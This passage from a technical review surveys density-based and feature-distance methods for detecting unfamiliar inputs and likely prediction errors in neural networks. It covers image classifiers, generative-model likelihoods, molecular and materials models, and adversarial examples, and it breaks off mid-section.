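The outlier flag would detect errors on these images with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.64. The networks were also less accurate on outliers among the noisy simulated images, by 13 to 25 percentage points. Among the noise-free images, the gap was small for three networks, and network B was more accurate on the outliers.

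Rainey and colleagues also checked whether networks with fewer outliers on an image set were more accurate on it. Across all 50 networks, the correlation between accuracy and the share of images not flagged as outliers was 0.36 on the real images from a similar angle. On the other three sets it was too weak to distinguish from zero, so counting outliers would be a poor way to choose between networks. Among the four networks examined closely, D had the most outliers on the steep-angle images (95.6%) and the highest accuracy (80.7%).

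## Density scores

A density score estimates how probable an input is under the distribution of the training data. Unlike the distance to a single neighbour, it depends on how many training examples are nearby. Suppose the training data come from four weather stations along a road, at kilometres 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 5. Kilometres 1.3 and 5.1 have the same nearest-neighbour distance, 100 metres, but kilometre 1.3 has three stations nearby and kilometre 5.1 has only one. Counting the training points within a fixed distance, as Schumacher and colleagues did for their maps, gives a crude density score that distinguishes the two locations.

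### Kernel and nearest-neighbour density

Kernel density estimation replaces the count with a smooth curve. It places a small bump, called a kernel, on every training point and adds up the bumps. For n training points and one variable, the estimate is

p(x) = [K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h)] / (n × h)

where K is the shape of the bump and h, the bandwidth, is its width. One common choice is the Epanechnikov kernel, K(u) = 0.75 × (1 − u²) for u between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. With a bandwidth of one kilometre, the estimated density is 0.54 at kilometre 1.3 and 0.19 at kilometre 5.1.

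In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024), Schultz, Wang and colleagues use this kernel to decide which predictions about materials to trust. They point out that a density can follow data of any shape, such as a ring with an empty middle. They standardise the variables, choose the bandwidth automatically and convert the density to a score between 0 (the densest part of the training data) and 1. The score is exactly 1 for any input more than one bandwidth from every training point so, unlike nearest-neighbour distance, it can't rank the most distant inputs.

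A second estimator fixes the number of neighbours instead of the width. If r is the distance to the k-th nearest training point, then

p(x) ≈ k / (n × V × rᵐ)

where m is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For k = 3, r is 0.3 kilometres at kilometre 1.3 and 3.9 kilometres at kilometre 5.1. Only r differs between inputs, so ranking inputs by this density gives the same order as ranking them by the distance to the k-th neighbour. The score that Sun and colleagues computed on learned features is therefore already a density score.

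### A Gaussian for each class

With hundreds of learned features, a simpler model of the data may be easier to fit. Mahalanobis scores assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The log density of features z under class c is

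log p(z | c) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ½ log det Σ − (m/2) log 2π

The last two terms are the same for every input and every class, so only the first affects the ranking. It is minus half the square of the Mahalanobis distance:

M(z, c) = √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

The class with the highest density is therefore the one with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, and the usual score is the distance to that class. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides the input's difference from the class mean in each feature by that feature's standard deviation. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An input that differs from the class mean only in the first feature, by 3, is at distance 1. An input that differs only in the second, by 1.5, is at distance 3, although it is closer to the mean in the original units.

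A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance also fits a single Gaussian to the features of all classes together. It subtracts the squared distance under this overall Gaussian from the squared distance to the nearest class. This removes the part of the distance that comes from features being unusual in ways unrelated to any particular class.

### House numbers and the likelihood of raw images

Deep generative models are neural networks that learn the distribution of the raw inputs. Many can compute a density, usually called the likelihood, for any image. Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that a system should refuse to make predictions for inputs with a low density, and good generative models later seemed to make this practical for photographs.

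Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with Glow, a type of model called a flow. A flow converts an image x into an equally long list of numbers z by steps that can be reversed, and is trained so that the lists follow a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. The log density of the image is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

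where the last term corrects for how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around x.

They trained the model on CIFAR-10 and applied it to SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They report the likelihood in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values (3,072). A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Images | Bits per dimension |
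|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of one constant colour | 0.589 |

The model assigned higher likelihoods to the house-number images than to the photographs it had been trained on. Their average log-likelihood was 1.075 bits per value higher than that of the CIFAR-10 test images. Each image has 3,072 values, so the density of a typical house-number image was about 2^3,300 times that of a typical test image. A detector that flagged images with low likelihoods would have accepted the house numbers more readily than the CIFAR-10 test images.

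Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. A flow trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers, so the effect goes in only one direction.

### Explanations for the high likelihoods

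Nalisnick and colleagues attribute much of the effect to variance. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house-number images vary less. If a model has learned a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation 0.5 will on average have a higher density under the model than its own training data, because they stay closer to the peak. Similarly, the house-number images fall within the range of CIFAR-10. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised the likelihood of both collections. The mathematical argument uses an approximation and covers only flows that stretch the space equally for every image, so it does not fully explain the effect in the other models.

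Image complexity is a related explanation. Bits per dimension can be read as the average number of bits that an ideal compressor based on the model would need for each pixel value. A plain image compresses well because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, so images of a single colour have the highest likelihood. A detailed photograph of a horse needs many more bits, even if the model was trained on thousands of horse photographs.

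A density model can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images because much of what it learns about pixels is local. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in photographs of both horses and house numbers. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) summarises earlier findings that these low-level patterns can dominate the likelihood and hide differences in what the pictures show. Some detectors therefore subtract an estimate of the image's complexity.

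The last explanation is that the most likely inputs need not resemble typical ones. For a list z of 3,072 independent numbers, each from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the log density is −½‖z‖² plus a constant. At the centre, ‖z‖² is 0. In a typical sample, the squares of the numbers average about 1, so ‖z‖² is about 3,072 and the log density is about 1,536 nats lower than at the centre (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). The density at the centre is thus about 10^667 times as high.

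Yet samples almost never fall near the centre. Nearly all are about √3,072, or 55.4, away from it, give or take 0.7. A ball around the centre with half that radius has 2^−3,072, or about 10^−925, of the volume of the full ball. Even a density 10^667 times as high does not make up for so little volume, so fewer than one sample in 10^250 falls inside the smaller ball. Statisticians call the region where almost all samples fall the typical set. An image of a single colour likewise has a very high density, but a training set of photographs contains almost nothing like it.

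This suggests a two-sided test, which flags an input if its likelihood is either much lower or much higher than that of typical training images. It could catch the house numbers, but it would still miss foreign images with ordinary likelihoods. The Gaussian example is only an analogy for what happened in Glow. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the house numbers had a slightly lower density than CIFAR-10 in the Gaussian space of z, and that their high likelihood came from the term for stretching rather than from being close to the centre of the model's Gaussian.

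### Changing the units can reverse the order

Density is probability per unit of the input, so it depends on the units. Converting kilometres to metres divides every density by 1,000, which does not change how inputs rank by density. A conversion that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can reverse the ranking.

Suppose a training set describes cars by their fuel consumption. The density is 0.20 per unit at 5 litres per 100 kilometres and 0.10 at 10 litres, so the more economical car is more typical. Someone else records the same cars in kilometres per litre, y = 100/x. The new density is the old one divided by the rate at which y changes with x:

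p(y) = p(x) / |dy/dx| = p(x) × x² / 100

The first car, now measured as 20 kilometres per litre, has a density of 0.20 × 25/100 = 0.05. The second, at 10 kilometres per litre, has a density of 0.10 × 100/100 = 0.10. The less economical car now scores as more typical, although the cars themselves have not changed. Images have the same problem because brightness can be stored on different scales.

The ratio of two densities does not depend on the units, because changing the units divides both densities by the same factor. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that dividing the density of the foreign inputs by the density of the familiar ones gives the score that catches the most foreign inputs at any given rate of false alarms. Computing this score requires knowing where the foreign inputs come from, which is usually impossible in advance.

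Järve and colleagues prove that the density of the familiar inputs is enough by itself if the foreign inputs are spread evenly over the space. But inputs spread evenly in litres per 100 kilometres are not spread evenly in kilometres per litre, so choosing the coordinates for a density score also means guessing which foreign inputs will turn up.

### Recent tests on foreign datasets

Järve and colleagues tested whether density works better on learned features than on pixels. They used the last-layer features of a ResNet-18 image classifier and fitted several density models to them, including a diffusion model, which is a generative model that learns to remove noise from data. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar images from two groups of foreign collections. "Near" collections resemble the training images more than "far" ones do. ImageNet-200 is a collection of photographs in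 200 classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Diffusion model | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model came close to the best scores, so estimating density in learned features can work. On ImageNet-200 it did worse than a single Gaussian, which Järve and colleagues say may be due to inadequate training. Kernel density was hardly better than guessing in most cases, even though the k-th-neighbour distance, which also estimates density, was among the best scores. One possible reason is that a kernel estimate uses the same bandwidth everywhere, while the neighbour search widens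 its radius until it finds k examples.

The Mahalanobis score depends on the features being Gaussian. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that in many networks they are not. The length of the feature vector varied far more between images than a Gaussian with a shared covariance would allow. In one such network, both familiar and foreign images with short feature vectors tended to have small Mahalanobis distances. Pictures of a single colour often produce short vectors, so the score missed some of the foreign images that should be easiest to detect.

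They divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians, as Sun and colleagues did for nearest neighbours. Across 44 networks trained on ImageNet, they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of foreign images wrongly accepted. Dividing by the length reduced this share from 42.5% to 34.9% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score, and from 41.8% to 38.9% for the relative one. The k-th-neighbour score wrongly accepted 48.9%. The revised Mahalanobis score was worse than the original in only three networks, two of which already had feature lengths close to what a Gaussian would produce.

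Sun and colleagues found that the neighbour score outperformed Mahalanobis distance on one CIFAR-10 network, so neither is reliably better. One reason to expect this, given by Li and colleagues, is that the best way to measure distance depends on the foreign data, which the person building the detector hasn't seen.

Rescaling is also limited by the small constant that programs often add to the variances to keep the calculation stable. Mahalanobis distance gives great weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary, which can reveal a small but unusual change there, but the added constant caps this weight. If a feature has a variance of 0.0001 and the constant is 0.01, its weight falls from 10,000 to about 99. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) shows that this cap can leave both Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores nearly unable to detect foreign inputs that differ from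 the training data only in such directions.

### Density and prediction error

None of these results measures whether a low density means a wrong answer, and a classifier can often be wrong even where the density is high. Suppose an input has one feature, and two equally common classes follow Gaussians with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1. The overall density is highest at the midpoint between the means, yet even the best possible classifier is wrong half the time there.

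| Feature value | Density | Chance of error | Distance to nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 2% | 1 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 12% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 50% | 1 |

The midpoint has the highest density of the three because both classes contribute to it, so a density score would rate it the safest. Mahalanobis distance does slightly better but can't distinguish the midpoint from −1, where the classifier is almost always right. Density can reveal errors caused by too few examples, but not those caused by overlapping classes.

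Schultz and colleagues studied numerical predictions, where classes can't overlap. They trained four kinds of model on five datasets, one of them artificial, and left out whole clusters of similar examples so that some test inputs were far from the training data. They called a prediction reliable if its error was smaller than the average error of always predicting the mean. For single predictions, kernel density separated reliable from unreliable ones better than chance in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but the margin varied greatly. They measured this separation by the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages the share of accepted predictions that are reliable over all cut-offs. For random forests predicting how fast atoms diffuse through a material, the area was 0.95, compared with 0.57 for guessing. For support vector models predicting the temperature at which materials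 become superconducting, it was 0.70, compared with 0.62 for guessing.

The high F1 scores of the cut-offs Schultz and colleagues recommend are weak evidence for the method. In seven of the 20 combinations, the cut-off with the best F1 score accepted practically every prediction, and when 62% of predictions are reliable, accepting all of them already gives an F1 score of 0.77. They also grouped the test inputs by density and checked whether each group's error was acceptable. Kernel density separated good groups from bad ones perfectly in 16 of the 20 combinations, though they warn that choosing the cut-off on the same data can exaggerate this. Density was again a better guide to average error than to the errors of single predictions. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applied such cut-offs to models of 33 materials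 properties, so that each new prediction is labelled as inside or outside the model's domain.

### Smoothing training error over a network's linear regions

*Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) connects density to error more directly. Its method applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. Each input switches some units on and others off. All inputs with the same on/off pattern form a region in which the network is a single linear function.

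The obvious approach would be to measure the training error in each region and use it to predict the test error there. But test inputs in deep networks mostly fall in regions that contain no training examples. Ji and colleagues therefore borrow evidence from regions with similar patterns:

1. Record the on/off pattern of every training input and whether the network classified it correctly.
2. Give each training input a weight that shrinks as its pattern differs from the test input's pattern in more units.
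3. Add up the weights, and rescale the total so that the values for all possible patterns sum to 1. The result is the density P around the test input.
4. Use the weights to average the training errors, correcting for how crowded the surroundings of each training input are. This is the smoothed training error.
5. Add a margin for the uncertainty of that average.

The final score is

bound = smoothed training error + (1/P) × √(log(2/δ) / 2N)

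where N is the number of training inputs and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The margin is inversely proportional to P. With few training inputs nearby, the smoothed error rests on little evidence, so the true value could be much higher. Doubling the density halves the margin.

The bound is far too loose to estimate the error rate. With 42,500 training images and δ = 0.001, the square root is about 0.0095, so the margin exceeds 1 whenever P is below 0.0095. P will usually be much smaller than that, because its values sum to 1 over an enormous number of possible patterns. The theorem also concerns the smoothed error, not the test error. Ji and colleagues use the logarithm of the bound only to rank inputs. They choose the δ and the rate of weight shrinkage that make the ranking best at finding errors on separate validation images. For speed, they use only the pattern of the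 last ReLU layer.

The score was tested on two kinds of network, VGG16 and ResNet50. The images with the highest bounds were discarded, and accuracy on the rest was averaged over many thresholds. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 90.4% for VGG16 and from 72.9% to 90.2% for ResNet50. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 91–92% to 98–99%.

These averages include thresholds that discard most of the images, so they don't give the accuracy at any particular rejection rate. They also seem to depend on how the thresholds are spaced. One other score ranked the errors of the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 slightly better than chance, yet its average accuracy was 49%, far below the 91% that the network achieves with nothing discarded. The AUROC for detecting errors is easier to interpret:

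| Score | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-100, VGG16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed error bound | 0.907 | 0.889 | 0.864 | 0.827 |
| Distance to nearest cluster of features | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| Distance to nearest class | 0.669 | 0.471 | 0.739 | 0.476 |
| Likelihood of the raw image | 0.520 | 0.577 | 0.622 | 0.630 |

The bound ranks errors well, though the entropy of the network's output probabilities does about equally well. The bound also uses the training error, so it is not a pure density score. A test image surrounded by misclassified training images gets a high bound even if the density is high. The experiments don't test a version without the training errors, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from density.

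Raw-image likelihood, computed with a flow, was only slightly better than guessing at finding errors. The same CIFAR-10 flow was far worse than guessing at recognising house numbers as foreign images, with an AUROC of 0.084, because it gave most of them a higher likelihood than the familiar images. More recently, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also found a difference between the two tasks. Simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassifications, while feature-based scores became more competitive on very different foreign images.

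Density scores are also hard to apply to language models because their training data are huge and usually not public. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore fits Gaussians to the features of tokens (words or parts of words) taken from high-quality answers. It then averages the Mahalanobis distance over the tokens of a new answer. This measures distance from high-quality answers rather than from the training set, so even if the score predicted error, that would not show that distance from the training data does.

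*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 warning signals for hallucinations, including Mahalanobis scores, on three language models and four tasks. Hallucinations are statements that a model's source text or expected knowledge doesn't support. Across the signals as a whole, the association with hallucination was often weak and varied with the task and the model. The ranking of the signals also changed substantially between settings.

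## Why learned features predict error better in some cases and worse in others

Distance in the learned features limits how much a network's predictions for two inputs can differ. In most networks that predict a number, the last step is a weighted sum of the learned features φ(x), with weights w and a constant b:

g(x) = w · φ(x) + b

For any two inputs x and x′, it follows that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

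If a test input's features are close to those of a training example, the network gives both nearly the same prediction. How accurate that prediction is for the test input depends on whether the true answers are also close. The true answers will be close if training removed only information that doesn't affect the answer from the features. If training also removed information that matters, two inputs can have the same features and very different answers.

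### An example with 100 irrelevant variables

Suppose each input has 101 variables and the true answer is twice the first, y = 2x₁, so the other 100 have no effect. A test input has x₁ = 1. Training example A also has x₁ = 1, but differs from the test input by 1 in each of the other variables. Training example B has x₁ = 4 and differs by 0.9 in each of the others. A network that fits this data well will have a learned feature close to 2x₁.

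| Training example | Raw distance | Distance in the learned feature | Difference in the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | √(100 × 1²) = 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | √(3² + 100 × 0.9²) = 9.5 | 6 | 6 |

By raw distance, B is the nearest neighbour, although its answer is off by 6. The learned feature puts A first.

If all 101 variables are independent and standard normal, x₁ accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the squared distance between two inputs, so the raw distance is almost entirely noise. A model could easily be wrong on a test input with x₁ = 4 and typical values for everything else, because the training data contain almost no examples with such a high x₁. Yet about 15% of ordinary inputs have a larger average squared distance to the training examples than this input does. In the learned feature, only about one ordinary input in 16,000 is as far from the mean.

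Fewer relevant variables also mean fewer dimensions, which can restore some of the contrast between near and far that distances lose in high dimensions.

### An example with a missing variable

Now suppose the true answer is y = x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ is 0 in every training example. A network can fit these examples perfectly with g = x₁, and its learned features may keep only x₁. A test input with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5 then has the same features as a training example with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0. The feature distance is 0, but the network predicts 3 and the true answer is 13.

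The test input is 5 away from the nearest training example in raw distance, and it is outside the convex hull of the training data because every training point lies on the line x₂ = 0. Either measure would have flagged it. In the learned features, the true answer changes from 3 to 13 over zero distance, so the limit on error from the first section holds only if L is infinite. Activity cliffs cause the same problem, but here it arises only because training discarded x₂.

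Weighting the raw variables by their importance to the model, as Meyer and Pebesma did for their maps, doesn't help. Because x₂ never varies, shuffling its values can't increase the model's error, so it gets a weight of zero.

In a real network, the effect of x₂ on the features depends partly on the training settings. When x₂ is always 0 in training, the data don't change its weights, so without weight decay they keep their random starting values. Setting x₂ = 5 would then shift the features by an arbitrary amount, and the distance might or might not be large enough to flag the input. Many networks use weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero and would gradually remove the effect of x₂.

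### Feature collapse and misread inputs

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps inputs that differ in important ways to nearly the same learned features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives it as a reason why distance and density in the learned features can fail to identify unfamiliar inputs. For example, the network in the first section placed dogs among its cats.

A network can have high test accuracy even when its features have collapsed. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two small networks learn to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Both are right about 99% of the time, but one gives the two classes strongly correlated features. The example with x₂ shows why accuracy can't reveal the problem, since the network makes no errors on a test set where x₂ is also always 0.

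Feature distance can also miss mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose a network misclassifies a sloppy 4 as a 9 because its early layers give the image features like those of the training 9s. The nearest training example is then very close, so the distance score wrongly indicates that the prediction is safe. Feature distance can catch mistakes on images that fall between the classes or far from all of them, but any error introduced before the layer where distance is measured also affects the distance.

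### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples produce the opposite mismatch, in which a tiny change in the pixels causes a large change in the features. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes the underlying property as expansion, meaning that a network can greatly stretch the distances between inputs.

A small change to an image can change a learned feature a lot because the image has thousands of pixels. Suppose one feature is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers all the others by 0.01. The altered image is 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.55 away from the original, whereas CIFAR-10 test images are on average 9.21 from the nearest training image. But all the changes raise the feature, by a total of 3,072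 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 3.1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only 0.06.

Pixel distance is useless for detecting adversarial attacks. Feature distance may also fail, even though the attack changes the features a lot, because a detector doesn't have the original image to compare with. It measures the distance to the nearest training example, and a successful attack may have moved the image's features close to those of training examples from the wrong class.

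### Comparisons on molecules

These arguments show that either kind of distance can predict error better, so the two have to be compared on real data. Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, compared them on metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. They described 1,901 complexes by 155 descriptors and trained a network to predict the energy difference between two electronic states. They then tested the network on 116 complexes from a database of experimentally studied compounds, chosen to be unlike the training set. The average error was 1.5 kcal/mol on the training data and 8.6 kcal/mol on the test complexes.

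They then accepted only the predictions for complexes within a cutoff distance of the training data, and tightened the cutoff step by step. With descriptor distance, they could accept 64 of the 116 predictions at an average error below 6 kcal/mol, but no cutoff brought the average below 5. With distance in the last layer's features, they could accept 76 predictions with the average error still below 6, and the closest 30 or so had an average error of 3.

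The advantage of learned features over descriptors was larger for small organic molecules. Janet and colleagues trained a second network on 6,614 molecules from QM9, a standard collection, and tested it on the remaining 127,000. Large errors were as common at short descriptor distances as at long ones, but distance in the learned features grew with the error.

Their explanation is that a network's successive layers limit the effect of weakly informative descriptors, which otherwise distort the distance, as in the example with 100 irrelevant variables. The advantage of learned features more likely came from how much weight each direction received than from having fewer dimensions. For the metal complexes, the learned features varied along more independent directions than the descriptors did, and estimating the error required many of those directions.

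Janet and colleagues also took the ten complexes with the largest feature distances, added them to the training set, and retrained the network. The average error fell from 8.6 to 7.1 kcal/mol. Leaving those ten out of the average without retraining lowered it to 7.7, which implies that their average error was about 18.

The method still missed some bad predictions. For one manganese complex, the network was wrong by 32 kcal/mol, but the error estimate based on feature distance was 9.4 kcal/mol, near the bottom of its range of 8 to 24. A similar failure occurs in classification when the learned features place an image of a 4 among images of 9s.

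Hirschfeld and colleagues tested both kinds of distance on five molecular datasets, using Tanimoto distance between fingerprints and Euclidean distance in the 300 features before the output. They repeated each test with eight random splits, and once with a split that put rarer molecular frameworks in the test set. Neither distance was consistently good at ranking errors, and neither was often among the better methods. No method did well on the lipophilicity dataset. Its laboratory measurements are noisy and cover a narrow range, so much of the apparent error may not come from the model. Hirschfeld and colleagues suggest that this variation between datasets explains why a method such as that of Janet and colleagues can look superior when tested on only two.

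### Typical errors and the largest errors

A later comparison helps to show where the learned features have an advantage. Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Scalable Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, turned each distance into error bars for the same network's predictions of molecular energy:

1. Set aside some molecules with known energies.
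2. Divide the network's error on each by that molecule's distance to the training data.
3. Find the ratio that, say, 95% of the molecules stay below.
4. For a new molecule, multiply its distance by this ratio to get the error bar.

If the new molecules come from the same source as those set aside, about 95% of the true energies will fall within the error bars for any distance measure. A better measure gives narrower bars because it assigns large distances only where large errors occur. The table shows the average size of the error bars on QM9, in thousandths of an electronvolt per molecule.

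| Intended coverage | Descriptor distance | Learned-feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| 95% | 111.3 | 99.9 |
| 99% | 201.6 | 147.0 |

At 68% coverage, feature distance and descriptor distance gave error bars of nearly the same size. At 99%, the error bars from feature distance were 27% smaller, because very large errors rarely occurred at short feature distances but did occur at short descriptor distances. In this test, learned features were therefore no better for typical predictions, but much better at identifying predictions unlikely to have very large errors. A rank correlation over all the molecules could easily hide this difference.

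### Distances without a reliable scale

Hu and colleagues also trained a network without any molecules containing fluorine and then tested it on molecules that did contain it. The average feature distance was 3.78 for new molecules without fluorine and 13.85 for those with it, which put the two groups in the right order. But the errors had grown much faster than the distance, so error bars that should have contained 90% of the true energies contained only 26%.

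Distances in learned features often lack a consistent scale because training rewards accurate outputs, not evenly spaced features. *How Molecular Generative Models Organize Molecular Identity* (2026) examines two models that generate molecules. In HierVAE, molecules in the same small neighbourhood were chemically similar, but the Euclidean distance between two neighbourhoods explained almost none of the variation in their chemical similarity. In MolMiner, which takes its coordinates from physical and chemical descriptors, the distance explained 33% of the variation with one type of fingerprint and 13% with another. The study didn't measure prediction error, but its results are a reason to distrust comparisons between large feature distances.

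Yu, Ho and Wang (2025), in *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tested both kinds of distance on networks that solve equations from physics. Such a network learns from noisy measurements and from a penalty for violating the equation. Its raw input is a position in space. Yu and colleagues first used each distance directly as an estimate of the error's spread, then rescaled that estimate by almost the same procedure as Hu and colleagues. The table shows how often the true value fell within error bars intended to contain it 95% of the time.

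| Problem | Distance | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | Raw | 100% | 96% |
| Two dimensions | Learned features | 84% | 95% |
| Three dimensions | Raw | 100% | 95% |
| Three dimensions | Learned features | 12% | 92% |

The 12% for the learned features mostly reflects units, since a distance of 0.1, whether in feature space or between raw inputs, need not correspond to an error of 0.1. After rescaling, the two distances are about equally good, and with 200 test points the gap between 95% and 92% could be chance. These figures concern the overall size of the error bars, so they don't show which distance ranks errors better. With only two or three raw variables, all of them relevant, a network also has little irrelevant variation to remove.

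Another approach uses distance only to find neighbours, then estimates the error from the neighbours' own errors. In *LTAU-FF*, Vita, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied this to networks that predict the forces on atoms. They recorded the network's error on every training atom throughout training. For a new atom, they averaged the recorded errors of the ten training atoms with the closest features. The estimates were well calibrated near the training data, but they tracked the true errors less well on simulations of the same molecule at 600 and 1,200 kelvin instead of 300. Vita and colleagues had expected this, because the method assumes that neighbours have similar errors, and even the nearest neighbours of a very unusual atom may be far from it.

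### Features from a less accurate model

The features that make a network accurate are not always the best ones for measuring distance. In *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials*, Musielewicz, Lan and colleagues (2024) studied EquiformerV2, a network that predicts the energy of molecules attached to catalyst surfaces. Rotating such a structure leaves its energy unchanged but alters many of EquiformerV2's features, because the network keeps information about directions through all its layers. A structure and a copy of it rotated by 90 degrees can therefore be far apart in the learned features.

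Musielewicz and colleagues predicted the errors of EquiformerV2 from distances measured in different sets of features. One set contained only the EquiformerV2 features that don't change under rotation. Another came from GemNet-OC, a less accurate network trained on the same data, whose features never change under rotation. They fitted the relationship between distance and error on about 25,000 structures, then tested it on structures from outside the training distribution. They sorted the test structures into 20 groups by predicted error and compared the predicted and actual error of each group. The table gives the R² of that comparison.

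| Source of the features | Features averaged over all atoms | Separate distance for each atom, then summed |
|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV2, all features | −14.71 | 0.67 |
| EquiformerV2, rotation-invariant features of atoms | −0.63 | 0.83 |
| EquiformerV2, rotation-invariant features of links between atoms | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.82 | 0.95 |

GemNet-OC's features predicted error better than any of EquiformerV2's own whenever the distance was computed atom by atom. How the atoms' features were combined also mattered. Averaging them before computing the distance can hide one unusual atom among a hundred ordinary ones, whereas computing a separate distance for each atom keeps it detectable.

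The 0.95 is the best result from 20 combinations evaluated on the same test set, so it is probably slightly too high. It also describes groups of structures, whereas for single structures the rank correlation between the GemNet-OC distance and the error was 0.47.

Using features from another network can solve the problem of rotation, but it may not solve feature collapse. In the example with x₂, training a second network on the same data would do just as little to make it keep x₂. The second network would have to be trained on different data, or for a different task, to preserve that feature.

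### Unfamiliar materials that are close to the training data

Researchers often try to make a test hard by leaving a whole category out of the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, built more than 700 such tests for models that predict formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements. Some tests left out every material containing a certain element, such as magnesium, and others left out every material with a certain crystal symmetry. Most of the tests were easy. When they left out one element at a time from a large database, a graph network reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and boosted decision trees did so for 68%.

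To find out why, Li and colleagues projected the graph network's learned features onto a plane with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then used kernel density to check whether each test material lay in a region with training data.

| Materials left out of training | Share in regions with training data |
|---|---|
| With five or more elements | 92% |
| Containing magnesium | 76% |
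| Containing oxygen | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | 13% |

The models did well on materials with five or more elements and badly on those with oxygen or hydrogen. Within a single test, predictions were also better where the training data was denser. Oxygen compounds in regions without training data had an R² close to 0, while some in well-covered regions had an R² above 0.9.

The researchers chose the density threshold themselves, and projecting onto a plane can distort distances. They report that the average error tended to fall as density rose, although density doesn't match individual errors perfectly. Hand-made descriptors could reveal the same pattern. When Li and colleagues left out a row of the periodic table, 93% of the test materials were in well-covered regions of the descriptors used by the decision trees, and the predictions were good.

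How a model represents an element helps explain these results. The graph network and the decision trees describe each element by properties such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table, so the properties of an element missing from training can still fall between those of elements in the training data. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that takes a text description of the material as input. It starts with a separate token for each element's symbol, and these tokens need not have anything in common. The language model did well on ordinary test data but was the worst model in most of the tests with a missing element.

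Adding training data reduced error only when the training set already covered the test materials well. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. For hydrogen compounds, in a different database, the error rose fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million structures, none of which contained hydrogen. Li and colleagues call this overfitting to the training domain but do not identify its root cause. The result is consistent with the x₂ example, where a million more examples with x₂ = 0 would contain no information about the effect of x₂.

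### Limits on shrinking and stretching

Several methods try to prevent feature collapse by making the network preserve distances during training. They aim to keep the feature distance between fixed multiples of the raw distance:

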